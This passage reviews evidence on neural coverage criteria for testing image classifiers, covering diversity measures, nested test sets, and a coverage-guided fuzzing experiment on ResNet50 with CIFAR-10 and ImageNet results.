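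To measure diversity, the researchers compared the average distribution of neuron outputs in different sets. Noisy copies of 100 varied images had a divergence of only 0.00008 from the full CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 0.011 for copies of 100 similar images, so copies can be nearly as diverse by this measure. But a small sample can match an average and still lack most of the unusual images. The classifiers were more than 92% accurate, so they would misclassify at most about eight of 100 random photographs, compared with up to 800 in the full test set. The ranking in the 2023 paper therefore seems reasonable for someone looking for natural failures.

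Kim and colleagues suggest comparing nested test sets, each of which contains the previous one, so that the larger set is at least as strong by any standard. This avoids the dispute, but a criterion that merely counted inputs would rank all nested sets correctly. They also suggest measuring how well criteria detect a variety of real or artificially introduced faults. This test is more demanding, and they note that researchers still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

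### NLC as a guide for fuzzing

One experiment in the 2023 paper does not depend on an assumed ranking, and Kim and colleagues consider it well designed. Yuan and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer that changed the brightness and contrast of images, and blurred, restyled, moved, scaled or rotated them. In each iteration, the fuzzer tried up to 50 changes and kept the first that raised coverage without altering the image too much. They also ran the fuzzer without coverage guidance. The table shows how many of the images it kept made a ResNet50 fail.

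| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Top-50 patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Unlike the guided runs, the unguided run had no limit on how much a change could alter an image, and it kept the first change it tried. The result for top-50 patterns on ImageNet is a better baseline. Nearly every image has its own pattern on this network, so the criterion accepts practically any change, and guidance by patterns was close to an unguided run with the limit in place. Under that guidance, 72% of the images failed, compared with 99.8% under NLC. The NLC images were also slightly more natural by one measure (a Fréchet Inception Distance of 98.9, against 101.1) and led to wrong predictions in 732 classes, compared with 711.

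This is better evidence for coverage guidance than the earlier fuzzing studies provide, but it does not show that NLC finds more failures for the same effort. A fuzzer guided by NLC may try many changes for every image it keeps, whereas one guided by patterns nearly always keeps the first changed image that passes the limit. Comparing them with equal numbers of attempted changes would show how much of the advantage remains.
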